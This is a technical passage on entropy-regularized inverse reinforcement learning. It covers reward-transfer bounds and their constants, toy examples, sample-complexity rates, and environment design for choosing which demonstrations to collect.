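The proof bounds η starting from the curvature of h as a function of the action probabilities, which is at least τ for Shannon entropy. Since h̄ weights each state by how often it is visited, the least-visited state contributes the factor ν_min. A change in the policy also changes which states the agent reaches later, so the occupancy measure can move up to H_γ times as far as the action probabilities. Curvature scales with the inverse square of distance, which gives the factor 1/H_γ². For Tsallis entropy, the bound is smaller by another factor of 2|A|, because the curvature can be as low as τ/2 and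 the proof must convert between two measures of distance.

The constant σ depends on L, the limit on how fast the gradient of h̄ can change. For Shannon entropy, the entry of this gradient for action a in state s is τ log π(a|s). If the action or the state is rare, a tiny change in the occupancy measure is a large relative change in π(a|s), so the gradient changes quickly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour obtain

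L = 2τ |S| |A| / (ν_min π_min),

where π_min is a lower limit on every action probability that a reward in the class can produce. The factor |S||A| is the price of bounding a matrix by its largest entry. In the proof of the lower bound on regret, the occupancy measure moves by α times the reward error, and it has to stay in the region where L applies. The error can be as long as D, so they choose α = τ/(LD), which gives

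σ = τ/(LD) = ν_min π_min / (2D |S| |A|).

Most of these factors are moderate in a small problem, but π_min can be extremely small. With Shannon entropy, the action probabilities are proportional to exp(q*(s,a)/τ). An action can cost up to 2R per step for the rest of the horizon, so the gap in q* can be as large as 2R H_γ, and this gap appears in the exponent. With Tsallis entropy, the optimal policy is

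π*(a|s) = (τ / (x_s − q*(s,a)))²,

where x_s makes the probabilities sum to one. The probability of a bad action therefore falls only with the square of the gap. The gradient of the Tsallis regularizer changes at a rate of up to π_min^(−3/2), which turns the square into the cube in σ.

The toy target, where the agent can't leave state 1, shows the difference. Suppose action 0 in state 0 earns 1 and everything else earns −1, so crossing to state 1 gives up all future gains. At τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, a Shannon expert in state 0 crosses about once in a million steps, and a Tsallis expert about once in 200. At γ = 0.99, the probabilities are about 10⁻⁵⁷ for Shannon and one in 14,000 for Tsallis.

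### The two-source bound in numbers

Substituting these constants into the two-source theorem gives a multiplier of 1/(ησ) on the fitting error, before the angle factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2). For Shannon entropy it is

2 H_γ² D |S| |A|^(2 + H_γ) exp(2R H_γ/τ) / (ν_min² τ),

and for Tsallis entropy it is

4√2 H_γ⁵ D |S| |A|² (2R/τ + 3√|A|)³ / (ν_min² τ).

If rewards in the toy problem lie between −1 and 1, then R = 1 and D = 4. The problem has two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and a uniform start, so H_γ is 10 and ν_min is at least 0.05. At τ = 1, the Shannon constants are η = 0.0005 and σ = 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, which give a multiplier of 1.3 × 10¹⁸. The Tsallis constants are η = 0.000125 and σ = 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, which give a multiplier of 1.8 × 10¹².

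In this problem, a policy's Shannon-regularized regret can't exceed 2.7, because its average reward can fall short of the best by at most 2 and its entropy by at most log 2. For the toy sources at β = 0.75, where the angle factor is 10.6, the Shannon bound improves on this limit only if the fitting error is less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. In double-precision arithmetic, 1 + 10⁻¹⁹ rounds to 1. The Tsallis bound improves on its limit of 2.8 only if the fitting error is less than about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³.

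Lowering the temperature makes the Shannon multiplier explode, while the Tsallis multiplier grows at most like 1/τ⁴:

| τ | Multiplier, Shannon | Multiplier, Tsallis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 × 10¹³ | 5.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 1 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹² |
| 0.5 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 8.1 × 10¹² |
| 0.1 | 1.9 × 10⁹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |

A nearly deterministic expert almost never takes an inferior action, so the demonstrations provide little information about how inferior it is. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that transferable rewards are easier to recover with Tsallis entropy. But the regularizer models how the expert behaves, so we can't choose Tsallis entropy for its better constants. If the expert's mistakes become exponentially rarer as they get worse, the Shannon constants apply.

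A longer horizon also increases the Tsallis result by more than the power of H_γ in the formula suggests. A uniform start guarantees only that ν_min is at least (1 − γ)/|S|, so 1/ν_min² contributes another factor of H_γ²|S|². In the toy problem, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the Tsallis result by 10⁷ and raises the Shannon result to about 10¹²⁷.

### How much of this is real?

Part of the Shannon multiplier comes from a loose step that is easy to repair. To bound π_min, the proof compares the highest conceivable q*, which includes the maximum entropy bonus at every later step, with a lowest value that includes no bonus at all. But an optimal agent can always collect the full bonus by acting at random, so its value is never that low. Counting the bonus on both sides gives

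π_min ≥ exp(−2R H_γ/τ)/|A|,

without the extra factor of |A|^(H_γ) in the denominator. In the toy problem this lowers the multiplier by a factor of 2¹⁰, to 1.2 × 10¹⁵. With four actions and γ = 0.99, it would remove a factor of 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

Much more of the looseness comes from assuming several worst cases at the same time. The proof uses σ only in the sources and η only in the target, and in the toy problem we can compute the best values of both from the Hessian of f*. In the target, the largest curvature that any reward in the class produces is about 1.29, so the theorem holds there with η = 0.78 instead of the guaranteed 0.0005. The guaranteed value assumes both that state 0 has its minimum weight and that a change of policy there has effects over the whole horizon. These can't both happen, because state 0 has a low weight only if the agent leaves it immediately, and then its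 policy there soon stops mattering.

In the two sources at β = 0.75, the smallest curvature is about 0.033, which can replace 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ as the value of σ. No reward in the class makes any action there rarer than about 0.9%, whereas the general formula allows for a probability of 10⁻¹². With these values, 1/(ησ) is about 39, and after including the angle factor, the regret in this target is at most about 410 times the fitting error. A fitting error of 0.0002 would therefore guarantee a regret below 0.1. So the theorem can give a usable guarantee with computed constants, at least for a specific target and in a problem small enough to compute the curvature for every reward in the class.

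But no proof could remove the exponential for all environments. One example uses two sources with γ = 0.99 and τ = 1. In both, state 1 has no exit, and action 0 keeps the agent in state 0. Action 1 moves the agent from state 0 to state 1 with probability 1 in one source and 1/2 in the other. The true reward is again 1 for action 0 in state 0 and −1 for everything else. The learned reward differs only in giving 1 instead of −1 for action 1 in state 0.

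Both experts avoid action 1 because of where it leads, and would do so under either reward. The fitting error is about 2 × 10⁻²⁹ in the source where crossing is less certain, and smaller in the other. In a target where the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does, an agent using the learned reward picks the two actions in state 0 equally often, although one is worse by 2, and its regret is 0.32. This regret is roughly 10²⁸ times the fitting error. The 0.5° angle between the sources accounts for a factor of 46,000, and the remaining factor of about 3 × 10²³ must come from 1/(ησ).

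A driver who never steers toward a cliff poses the same problem. The demonstrations show that the driver avoids the cliff but give little evidence of whether the driver also dislikes the turn itself. With Tsallis entropy, the experts would still take action 1 occasionally, and the larger of the two fitting errors would be about 10⁻⁵.

### The windy grid

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour test the theory on a six-by-six grid with four moves, a version of the WindyGridworld from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. One expert faces a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength, β. They set β to 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 and use 10³, 10⁴, 10⁵ or 10⁶ demonstrations of 100 steps from each expert.

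Each of the 10 repetitions uses a new true reward, which assigns 1 or −1 to each of 10 state-action pairs chosen at random from the 144. The experts are optimal for this reward with Shannon entropy regularization at τ = 0.3. The learning algorithm starts from a reward whose entries are drawn from a standard normal distribution and takes 30,000 gradient steps. At each step, it computes the optimal policy for the current reward in each source, samples 100 trajectories from each policy, and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference between the policies' behavior and the experts'.

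They then use the learned reward in two targets. One has a south wind of strength 1. The other has no wind, but the effects of the four actions are rotated, so that the action for "up" moves the agent right, "right" moves it down, and so on.

The effects are in the direction the theorem predicts. A stronger wind increases the second principal angle, which brings the learned reward closer to the true one (modulo constants) and lowers the regret in both targets. More demonstrations also bring the learned reward closer to the true one. The paper plots medians over the 10 repetitions, with the 20th and 80th percentiles.

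The angle matters more in the target with rotated actions, probably because a shaping change adds a term to each action's reward that depends on where the action leads. If this term is barely detectable from the sources, it can remain in the learned reward. After the rotation, the same action leads to a different cell, so the term no longer cancels against later rewards. In the south wind, by contrast, moving left or right still takes the agent left or right, although the wind also pushes it down.

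When the angle was small, the learned reward depended heavily on the random starting reward. The theory also explains this. Gradient steps hardly correct the reward in directions that neither expert reveals, so the initial values stay mostly unchanged there. These values can cause large errors, because a random start is typically about 12 away from the true reward modulo constants, while the true reward has a length of only about 3.

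The experiment also needed a lot of data. With 10⁶ demonstrations, each expert contributes 100 million steps on a grid of 36 cells. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this need for data to overfitting, since the algorithm fits the experts' observed state-action frequencies, including random fluctuations. They suggest using a reward class with fewer parameters.

The experiments don't test the size of the constants. The algorithm could choose any reward whose entries' absolute values sum to at most 1,000, so R is 1,000. The factor exp(2R H_γ/τ) is then at least 10²⁸⁹⁵, whatever the discount factor. Even if every entry were limited to between −1 and 1, the factor would be exp(6.7 H_γ), or about 10²⁹ at γ = 0.9. The theorem's bound is too large to be useful at these values, but the learned rewards still improved with the angle, as the theorem predicts.

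The experiment does not isolate the effect of the angle either. Changing the wind strength also changes the experts' policies and how often they visit each cell, which affects how much can be learned from their demonstrations. A cleaner test would vary the angle while holding the curvature in the sources roughly fixed, and check whether regret grows like 1/sin²(θ₂/2). There is no similar experiment for the single-source theorem or for Tsallis entropy.

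### Are the bounds tight?

The theorems show that a large angle and a tiny fitting error are sufficient for the reward to transfer, but a reward that fails these conditions may still transfer well. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave to future work the questions of which conditions are necessary and when the constants can be improved.

The toy problem already shows that the dependence on the angle is of the right order. The exponential example shows that 1/(ησ) is sometimes huge for a good reason. A matching lower bound would have to combine the two. For a wide range of values of η, σ and θ₂, it would need to exhibit two sources, a target and two rewards in the class such that the fitting error is at most ε̂ in both sources but the regret in the target is at least a fixed fraction of

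ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)],

with the best possible η and σ for those environments. This is demanding because the same reward error has to be the worst case in every step of the proof. It must lie midway between the two shaping subspaces, where the experts' behavior responds least to the reward, and it must also point in the direction in which the target policy responds most.

In the toy problem, these worst cases do not coincide. For small errors around r^E, the two fitting errors and the regret are quadratic functions of the reward error, given by the Hessians in the three environments, so we can compute exactly the largest possible ratio of the regret in the target to the larger fitting error. At β = 0.75, this ratio is about 1.4. The worst error is a mistaken preference between the two actions in state 1, because the best agent spends 94% of its time there in the target and the second expert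 only 66%. The bound with the best constants, 410, is about 290 times too high for small errors. At β = 0.01, the exact ratio is about 5,900, and the worst error is again one that adds little to the fitting error in either source.

Villin and colleagues base their guarantees on a similar comparison of Hessians, which needs neither η nor a minimum weight for every state. But their results are also upper bounds, and they still describe the 2024 theorems as sufficient conditions.

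The negative results so far address other questions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that rewards that depend on the next state, a problem described earlier, rule out a guarantee of exact transfer to any different transition law, and that potential shaping rules out such a guarantee when the discount factor changes. Neither result contains rates or constants. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) do prove a quantitative lower bound on the error of any method that estimates the reward from demonstrations in the source, but it does not bound regret in a target.

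A lower bound that applies to every learning algorithm would be even harder to prove. The theorem covers any reward that fits the experts, including an unlucky choice such as the reversed reward, but an algorithm can choose among the rewards that fit. When β is small, the zero reward also fits both toy sources almost perfectly. An agent trained on it in the target acts at random, with a regret of 0.018 if the true reward is r^E and 0.084 if it is −r^E. Training on −r^E when the true reward is r^E gives a regret of 0.481. An algorithm that hedges by choosing the zero reward could therefore do better than the bound suggests, even when the data can't be used to distinguish r^E from −r^E.

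## How many demonstrations are needed?

The regret bounds take the fitting error ε̂ as given. To work out how many demonstrations are needed, we must know how ε̂ depends on n, the number of demonstrations from each expert. In 2024, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gave an algorithm whose fitting error falls at least as fast as 1/√n. Their 2026 paper improves this to 1/n for rewards linear in known features.

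### An algorithm for several experts

The 2024 algorithm searches for the reward that minimizes the sum of the K experts' suboptimalities, each in its own environment. It starts from any reward whose entries' absolute values sum to at most 1, and repeats four steps:

1. In each source, compute a nearly optimal policy for the current reward.
2. Run each policy in its source and record the discounted frequency of every state-action pair.
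3. Subtract the expert's recorded frequencies from the policy's, and add up these differences over the sources.
4. Move the reward a small step in the opposite direction to this sum. If the result is outside the reward class, replace it with the nearest reward inside.

Each step lowers the reward where the computed policies go more often than the experts and raises it where the experts go more often. The output is the average of the rewards from all the steps.

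Theorem 4.1 of the paper guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitting error is at most ε̂ in every source after 256K²/ε̂² iterations, if each expert provides

n = 128 K log(6|S||A|/δ) / ε̂²

demonstrations. Each demonstration needs about log(16K/ε̂)/log(1/γ) steps, so that the part after the cutoff hardly matters.

The proof first bounds the sampling noise using Hoeffding's inequality, which puts every recorded frequency within about 1/√n of its true value. The absolute values of a reward's entries sum to at most 1, so the noise changes any reward's score by at most the largest error in a single frequency. A standard result on gradient descent then shows that, after T iterations, the average reward's sum of suboptimalities is within 4K/√T of the best possible sum. The best possible sum is zero because the true reward makes every expert optimal. No term in the sum can be negative,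 so the bound on the sum also applies to each expert's suboptimality.

In the windy grid, which has 144 state-action pairs, a million demonstrations from each of two experts guarantee a fitting error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, for rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The true rewards' absolute values sum to 10 in that experiment, and allowing rewards that large raises the error bound to 0.5.

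The algorithm also needs a lot of computation. For two experts and ε̂ = 0.01, the theorem requires about 10 million iterations, each of which solves two reinforcement learning problems and simulates new trajectories. For a single expert, *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) avoids solving a full reinforcement learning problem at each iteration. Its algorithm improves the policy only once between reward steps, using a simulator that can start from any state and action. The expected number of simulated steps is of order 1/ε² for a fitting error of ε, and 1/ε⁴ for a policy within a total variation distance of ε from the expert's, because this distance can be as large as the square root of the fitting error. This reduces the simulation needed, but not the number of demonstrations.

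### What a large multiplier costs

The bound for two sources multiplies the fitting error by M = 1/[ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]. Together with Theorem 4.1, it gives

regret ≤ M √(256 log(6|S||A|/δ) / n).

Halving this bound takes four times as many demonstrations. For a fixed regret, the required n grows with the square of M, and therefore with the fourth power of 1/sin(θ₂/2). If a small angle between the sources halves, we need 16 times as many demonstrations. In the toy problem, lowering β from 0.75 to 0.01 multiplies the required n by about 85 million, even if η and σ stay the same.

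The toy rewards lie between −1 and 1, and their absolute values can sum to 4. The noise in a score can therefore be up to four times as large, so n must be 16 times as large, or about 25,000/ε̂² for 95% confidence. With the constants computed earlier, a regret of at most 0.1 at β = 0.75 requires a fitting error of about 0.0002, which needs 600 billion demonstrations from each expert. The general formulas for Shannon entropy give about 5 × 10⁴⁴.

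### Why the fitting error can fall as 1/n

These numbers are so high partly because the proof treats the fitting error as proportional to the noise. But we saw earlier that near the true reward, the fitting error grows with the square of the reward error. If the noise moves the learned reward by about 1/√n, the fitting error should be about 1/n.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) make this argument precise for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the states and actions may be continuous. They assume Shannon entropy and a reward of the form r_w(s,a) = ⟨w, φ(s,a)⟩, with m known features φ and an unknown parameter vector w. In a driving task, the features might be speed and distance to the next car. The inverse problem then minimizes

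L(w) = J*(w) − ⟨w, φ^E⟩,

where J*(w) is the best regularized value under r_w, and φ^E is the expert's expected total of each feature over a trajectory. With finite data, we have to replace φ^E with the average over the n demonstrations.

This replacement changes only the linear term, so the noise tilts the loss function but doesn't change its curvature. With a single parameter and constant curvature c, a tilt of g moves the minimum by g/c. At the new minimum, the exact loss is g²/(2c) above its lowest value. The tilt is of order 1/√n, so the increase in loss is of order 1/n.

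With several parameters, the Hessian H of J* replaces c, and the natural measure of the error x = ŵ − w^E is the Hessian norm, ‖x‖_H² = xᵀHx. For small errors, half of this squared norm is approximately the fitting error. Theorem 4.4 of the paper shows that if the expert is optimal for some w^E in the class, then for large enough n, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a numerical constant,

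‖ŵ − w^E‖_H² ≤ m* log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(λn²).

Here m* is an effective number of parameters, B bounds the feature totals, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H, which must be positive. The KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learned policy's has the same bound divided by τ, so it also falls as 1/n.

### What the Hessian measures

The Hessian equals τ times the Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitively the distribution of the data depends on the parameters. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive an explicit formula:

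xᵀHx = (1/τ) Σₜ E[Aₜ(x)²].

The advantage Aₜ(x) is the expected future total of the reward r_x after the expert's action, minus the average of this total over the actions the expert might have taken. It is always zero for shaping changes, so they have zero curvature. The paper proves that the same directions have zero curvature for every w.

Suppose there is one state and two actions at τ = 1, where the first action has reward 0 and the second has reward w. If the expert takes the second action with probability p, the curvature is p(1 − p). At w = 0 the curvature is 0.25, and estimating w from a million observed choices gives a standard error of 0.002. At w = 10 the expert takes the first action only about once in 22,000 choices, so the curvature is 0.000045 and the standard error is 0.15, which is 74 times larger. With n observed choices, the expected squared error in the Hessian norm is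 1/n in both cases.

The theorem's proof requires that the curvature not shrink too much between the true parameters and the estimate. The 2024 paper used the constant σ for this. The 2026 paper uses pseudo-self-concordance, which limits relative changes in the curvature. Moving w by a distance ℓ multiplies or divides the curvature in any direction by at most exp(B_A ℓ/τ), where B_A bounds the total advantage of the features along a trajectory. In the one-state example, B_A is 1, and moving from w = 10 to w = 11 divides the curvature by about e, even though it is already tiny at w = 10.

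This property follows from the derivatives of J*. The second derivative in a direction x is the average of Z_x²/τ, where Z_x is the sum of the advantages Aₜ(x) along a trajectory. Differentiating once more in a direction z gives the average of Z_x² Z_z/τ². Since |Z_z| is at most B_A‖z‖, the third derivative is at most B_A‖z‖/τ times the second.

The Hessian weights each state by how often the expert visits it, so reward errors in rarely visited states get little weight. The theorem therefore doesn't require a minimum weight for every state. If λ is zero, we can restrict the analysis to the directions with positive curvature.

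Low curvature still delays the point at which the 1/n rate applies. The theorem requires n to be larger than a multiple of B_A² m*/(τ²λ). In the one-state example with w = 10, this is about 22,000, the number of choices after which we expect to see the rare action once. A second version of the theorem has no such threshold, but its bound is larger by a factor that grows with the size of the reward class divided by τ.

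### A lower bound, and noise from transitions

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can beat the 1/n rate. Even if w^E is known to lie in some tiny region, some w^E in that region gives a squared Hessian-norm error of at least a constant times τm/n, with probability at least one half, once n is large. If the dynamics and starting state are deterministic, m* equals τm, so the upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithmic factors.

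m* is larger when transitions are random, because a demonstration's feature totals then depend on luck as well as the expert's choices. For example, a driver who meets few red lights covers more distance, and an algorithm that matches average distance can wrongly infer a stronger preference for speed.

An alternative is to choose the reward whose optimal policy makes the expert's observed actions most likely. This maximum-likelihood method depends on what the expert did in each state, and ignores how lucky the expert was in reaching it. The two losses are related by

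τ · (negative log-likelihood) = (original loss) + (luck),

where the luck term adds up, over the steps, the value of the state that the expert actually reached minus its expected value. With unlimited data the luck averages out, so both methods have the same solutions. With deterministic dynamics it is zero for every demonstration, so they also agree on finite data. But with random transitions and finite data, they can return different rewards.

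The difference is large in the toy problem. Suppose we know the reward is w in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The true w is 1, β is 0.01, and we have a million demonstrations from each expert. The original method compares the discounted time the experts spend in state 1 with the time optimal policies would spend there. The experts' combined time has a standard error of 0.000145, but changing w from 1 to 0 changes the predicted time by only 0.0000056. The estimate of w therefore has the wrong sign about 48% of the time.

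Maximum likelihood uses the second expert's choices in state 0 instead. The first ten steps of a million demonstrations include about 2.75 million such choices, enough to estimate w with a standard error of 0.13.

But maximum likelihood can be harder to compute. The original loss is convex, so any local minimum is a global one. The negative log-likelihood may not be convex when transitions are random. In the paper's two-step example, it is 1.29 at one reward, 1.48 at another and 1.64 halfway between them. A search that only moves downhill could therefore stop at the wrong reward. The authors expect maximum likelihood to close the gap to the lower bound, but leave open whether any method is both statistically optimal and efficient to compute when transitions are random.

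### Fitting a policy first

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the problem into two steps. The first fits a policy to the expert's actions by maximum likelihood, with an optional penalty on complex policies. The second takes τ times the logarithm of this policy and removes its shaping part by least squares, weighting each state-action pair by how often the expert visits it. The data are a single trajectory of N steps, so nearby observations are dependent. The bounds therefore divide N by the mixing time, the number of steps after which the state of the process depends little on where it started.

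If a policy class with a fixed number of parameters contains the expert's policy, both the KL divergence and the squared reward error fall as 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. Removing the shaping part is a projection, so it cannot increase the error from the first step. The paper also covers neural-network policies for continuous states, where the rate depends on the state dimension and the smoothness of the optimal q*. If q* has two derivatives, the rate is N^(−2/3) for two-dimensional states and N^(−1/3) for eight-dimensional ones. A lower bound for a closely related set of rewards has the same exponents.

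These results bound the distance from the estimated reward to the least-squares reward, not to r^E. In the first toy source, r^E is itself a shaping change, so the least-squares reward is zero. More data only bring the estimate closer to the zero reward, which still has a regret of 0.018 in the target.

### Adversarial imitation

The transition law is often unknown, so an algorithm has to learn from acting in the environment as well as from demonstrations. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy (the learner) against a reward in the same way as adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. The method penalizes the learner's KL divergence from a reference policy, which is equivalent to an entropy bonus if the reference is uniform. It also penalizes the average squared reward over the states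 and actions that the expert and the learner visit.

They prove that the imitation gap is at most of order 1/n plus one over the number of episodes in which the learner acts. The gap measures how much the learner and the reward could each still improve their own objective if the other stayed fixed. The quadratic penalty makes the loss curved in the reward, and the proof uses this curvature to absorb the noise from the demonstrations and the learner's episodes.

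Zhou and colleagues point out that their rate applies to the gap when both penalties have fixed strength. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that the worst-case rate for the unpenalized difference in score is 1/√n when experts act randomly.

The result doesn't bound the error in the reward either. With an unrestricted reward class, the reward that best separates the expert from the learner is positive where the expert goes more often and negative where the expert goes less often. If the learner copied the expert perfectly, this reward would be zero everywhere, whatever r^E was. An agent trained on it in an environment with new dynamics could therefore do badly even if the imitation gap was tiny.

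### From one environment to another

The 2026 theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bounds the error in w, but in the norm given by the source's Hessian, Hₛ. For a small error x, the demonstrations limit xᵀHₛx, while the regret in a target is about half of xᵀHₜx, where Hₜ is the target's Hessian. If some direction has zero curvature in the source but not in the target, more demonstrations may not reduce the regret at all. Otherwise the regret falls as 1/n, multiplied by the largest ratio of target curvature to source curvature.

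In the example with a single parameter w, the second source at β = 0.01 has a curvature of 0.0000056 at the true reward, compared with 0.013 for the target. A small error in w therefore causes about 2,300 times as much regret in the target as fitting error in the source. The 1/n rate does not reflect this difference because, with maximum likelihood and enough data, the average fitting error is about the same for every positive β. A smaller β increases the error in w but reduces its effect in the source. Similarly, the theorem can leave out states that the expert rarely visits, even though the agent may visit them often in a target.

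The faster rate still helps if we have two suitable sources. We can treat them as a single environment in which a coin toss at the start decides which transition law applies, so the 2026 theorem covers this case too. If the features let the two experts together determine w, both fitting errors fall as 1/n. Substituting these errors into the two-source bound would make the regret also fall as 1/n. The required n would then grow with M instead of M², and halving a small angle would require four times as many demonstrations instead of 16. The two-source bound is for discounted tasks, so a version for a fixed number of steps would need its own constants. M still contains η and σ, so the bound again requires a minimum weight for every state.

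We can estimate how many demonstrations the toy problem needs at β = 0.75 from the standard large-sample theory of maximum likelihood. Suppose each demonstration ends with probability 0.1 after every step. The reward has three unknown parameters, apart from a constant. With n demonstrations from each expert, the sum of the two fitting errors is below about 0.39/n with 95% confidence. Reducing this sum to 0.0002 therefore takes about 2,000 demonstrations from each expert, compared with the 600 billion that Theorem 4.1 requires.

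## In which environments should the expert be observed?

Demonstrations are far more useful in some environments than in others. In the second toy source at β = 0.01, the expert's actions hardly affect the next state, so they reveal little about how much better state 1 is than state 0. In the toy target, where the agent chooses whether to cross, a demonstration carries about 2,300 times as much information about this difference. So if we can choose where the expert acts, we should choose carefully. Changing the environment is often easy. Villin and colleagues point out that a robotics lab can easily change an object's starting position, mass or friction, while every demonstration takes up a skilled operator's time.

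### Choosing any task at all

Suppose that the expert always takes the best action, with no entropy bonus, and that we can add any known reward to the expert's own. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a binary search then finds the expert's reward. In their environment, one reference state has a reward of 0 and no exit, and in every other state the expert can either stay or move to the reference state. The expert stays in a state only if the expert's reward there plus the added reward is at least 0, and leaves only if the sum is at most 0.

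Each task therefore halves the interval that contains the expert's reward, and does so in every state at once. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten tasks narrow each state's reward to an interval of width about 0.002, however many states there are. The method requires observing what the expert does from every starting state, which takes more than one trajectory.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) showed that a logarithmic number of tasks is enough when the learner can change only the transition law. They also showed that when the learner must choose from a fixed list of environments, always picking the most informative one next reveals as much as the best possible selection, up to logarithmic factors.

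Amin and colleagues also study a learner that cannot choose its tasks. The learner acts first, and the expert gives a demonstration only if the learner makes a mistake, meaning a loss of more than ε. With d unknown reward parameters, their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, and no algorithm can guarantee fewer than on the order of d log(1/ε). But the learner may never learn the reward. If the same task keeps coming up, it can avoid all further mistakes by copying the first demonstration, and it then gets no new information about the reward.

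### Choosing where the current estimate would fail

In practice we usually have to pick from a limited set of environments. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) maintains a probability distribution over rewards, based on the demonstrations so far. For each environment, it computes the lowest average regret that any single policy can achieve over this distribution. It then requests the next demonstration in the environment where this regret is highest.

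If r^E and −r^E are equally likely in the toy problem, the best compromise is to act at random. This has zero regret under either reward in the first source, and an average regret of about 0.000003 in the second source at β = 0.01. In the target the average regret is 0.051, so the rule selects the target, where the two rewards lead to very different behavior.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the rule on mazes with three goals and some lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so its demonstrations don't reveal the other two. Their algorithm moved obstacles between rounds and located all three goals after three mazes with two demonstrations each.

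They also tested a version for continuous control, where the candidate rewards are separate estimates from the environments visited so far. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100, this version scored 71 in unseen variants of a continuous maze and 69 on a simulated swimming robot, while choosing the environments at random scored 53 on both. On two other robots, random choice did slightly better, but by less than the uncertainty in the scores. Learning a reward from a single environment scored lower than environment design on all four tasks. Two methods that imitated the expert in a single environment also scored lower, except on the swimming robot, where they scored 110 and 130.

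If the highest of these average regrets is zero, the average reward is optimal in every available environment. But Kleine Buening and colleagues do not prove how many demonstrations it takes to reach zero. The rule also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies it has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

Other criteria measure uncertainty about the reward directly. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which describes its study as preliminary, reports that choosing demonstrations with an information-based criterion produced better policies in small gridworlds. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes ranking possible demonstrations by how much ambiguity they would remove in the worst case.

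### Information gain

Villin and colleagues prove how fast the regret falls when the learner chooses the environments. The learner has a finite list 𝒫 of transition laws. In each of n rounds, it picks one law from the list and observes m demonstrations of T steps each. The aim is a reward whose regret is low in every environment on the list. As in the 1/n result of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), the expert maximizes reward plus Shannon entropy, and the reward is linear in known features φ with an unknown parameter vector w^E. (The letter m no longer stands for the number of features.)

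Let H_P be the Hessian of the optimal value under law P, evaluated at w^E. As we saw, for a small parameter error x, xᵀH_P x measures both how much regret x causes in P and how much a demonstration in P reveals about x.

After k rounds, the learner has accumulated the information

S_k = H_{P₁} + H_{P₂} + … + H_{P_k},

where P₁ to P_k are the laws it has picked, including repeats. The information gain of an environment P is

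g_k(P) = max over x of (xᵀH_P x) / (xᵀS_k x).

The maximum is taken over the joint identifiable subspace, which has dimension d_U and contains every direction of w that at least one environment on the list can help reveal. The gain is large if some reward error would cause a lot of regret in P but is hard to detect from the demonstrations so far.

In the toy problem, suppose we have observed the expert once in each source. The information gain of the target is about 1 when β is 0.75, but about 3,100 when β is 0.01, because we can then barely tell from the sources how much better state 1 is. If we keep the same two sources and β = 0.01, but use a target in which state 0 comes up 25% of the time whatever the agent does, the gain is only 0.73, because an agent there has no use for knowing how much better state 1 is.

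The two-source theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour includes the same factor of 98,000 for both targets, because the principal angle between the sources is the same. The theorem must hold even for a target that is sensitive to exactly the direction the sources measure worst. The information gain takes into account the target's actual sensitivity and can combine any number of sources. In the earlier example with three environments, every pair left some reward change undetected, so the angle bound was infinite. With all three Hessians combined, every non-constant change is detectable, so the gain is finite.

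Lemma 3.2 of Villin and colleagues turns the gain into a regret bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, once the learner has enough data, the estimate w_k satisfies

regret in P ≤ g_k(P) · ρ_k²

for every P on the list. Here ρ_k is the confidence radius. It limits the parameter error x = w_k − w^E through xᵀS_k x ≤ ρ_k², with

ρ_k² ≈ 40 (d⋆/m) log(3 d⋆ k m/(τδ)).

The effective dimension d⋆ plays the same role as the effective number of parameters in the 1/n result. It equals d_U times the largest ratio, over directions, of the variance of a demonstration's features to the curvature.

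The lemma follows from three bounds. The regret in P is at most xᵀH_P x by the exact integral formula for regret, provided that w_k is close enough to w^E that the curvature between them grows by at most a factor of e. xᵀH_P x is at most g_k(P) times xᵀS_k x by the definition of the gain, and xᵀS_k x is at most ρ_k².

The squared radius hardly changes from round to round, so the bound improves only as the gains fall. The proof uses a martingale argument because each choice of environment depends on earlier demonstrations, which rules out the usual argument for independent data. The martingale argument requires only that the noise in a new demonstration averages to zero given everything that came before.

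Villin and colleagues also change the loss function that the estimate minimizes. Random transitions can add noise to the recorded features in directions that an environment cannot reveal. The loss has no curvature in those directions, so the noise could make the estimate drift. To prevent this, they project each environment's data onto the directions that environment can reveal.

### Warm-up and active selection

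The learner can't compute the true gains because the Hessians depend on w^E, so it has to use the Hessians at its current estimate. These can be badly wrong. In the earlier one-state example, a learner that mistakes a reward gap of 10 for 0 would overestimate the information in a demonstration by a factor of more than 5,000.

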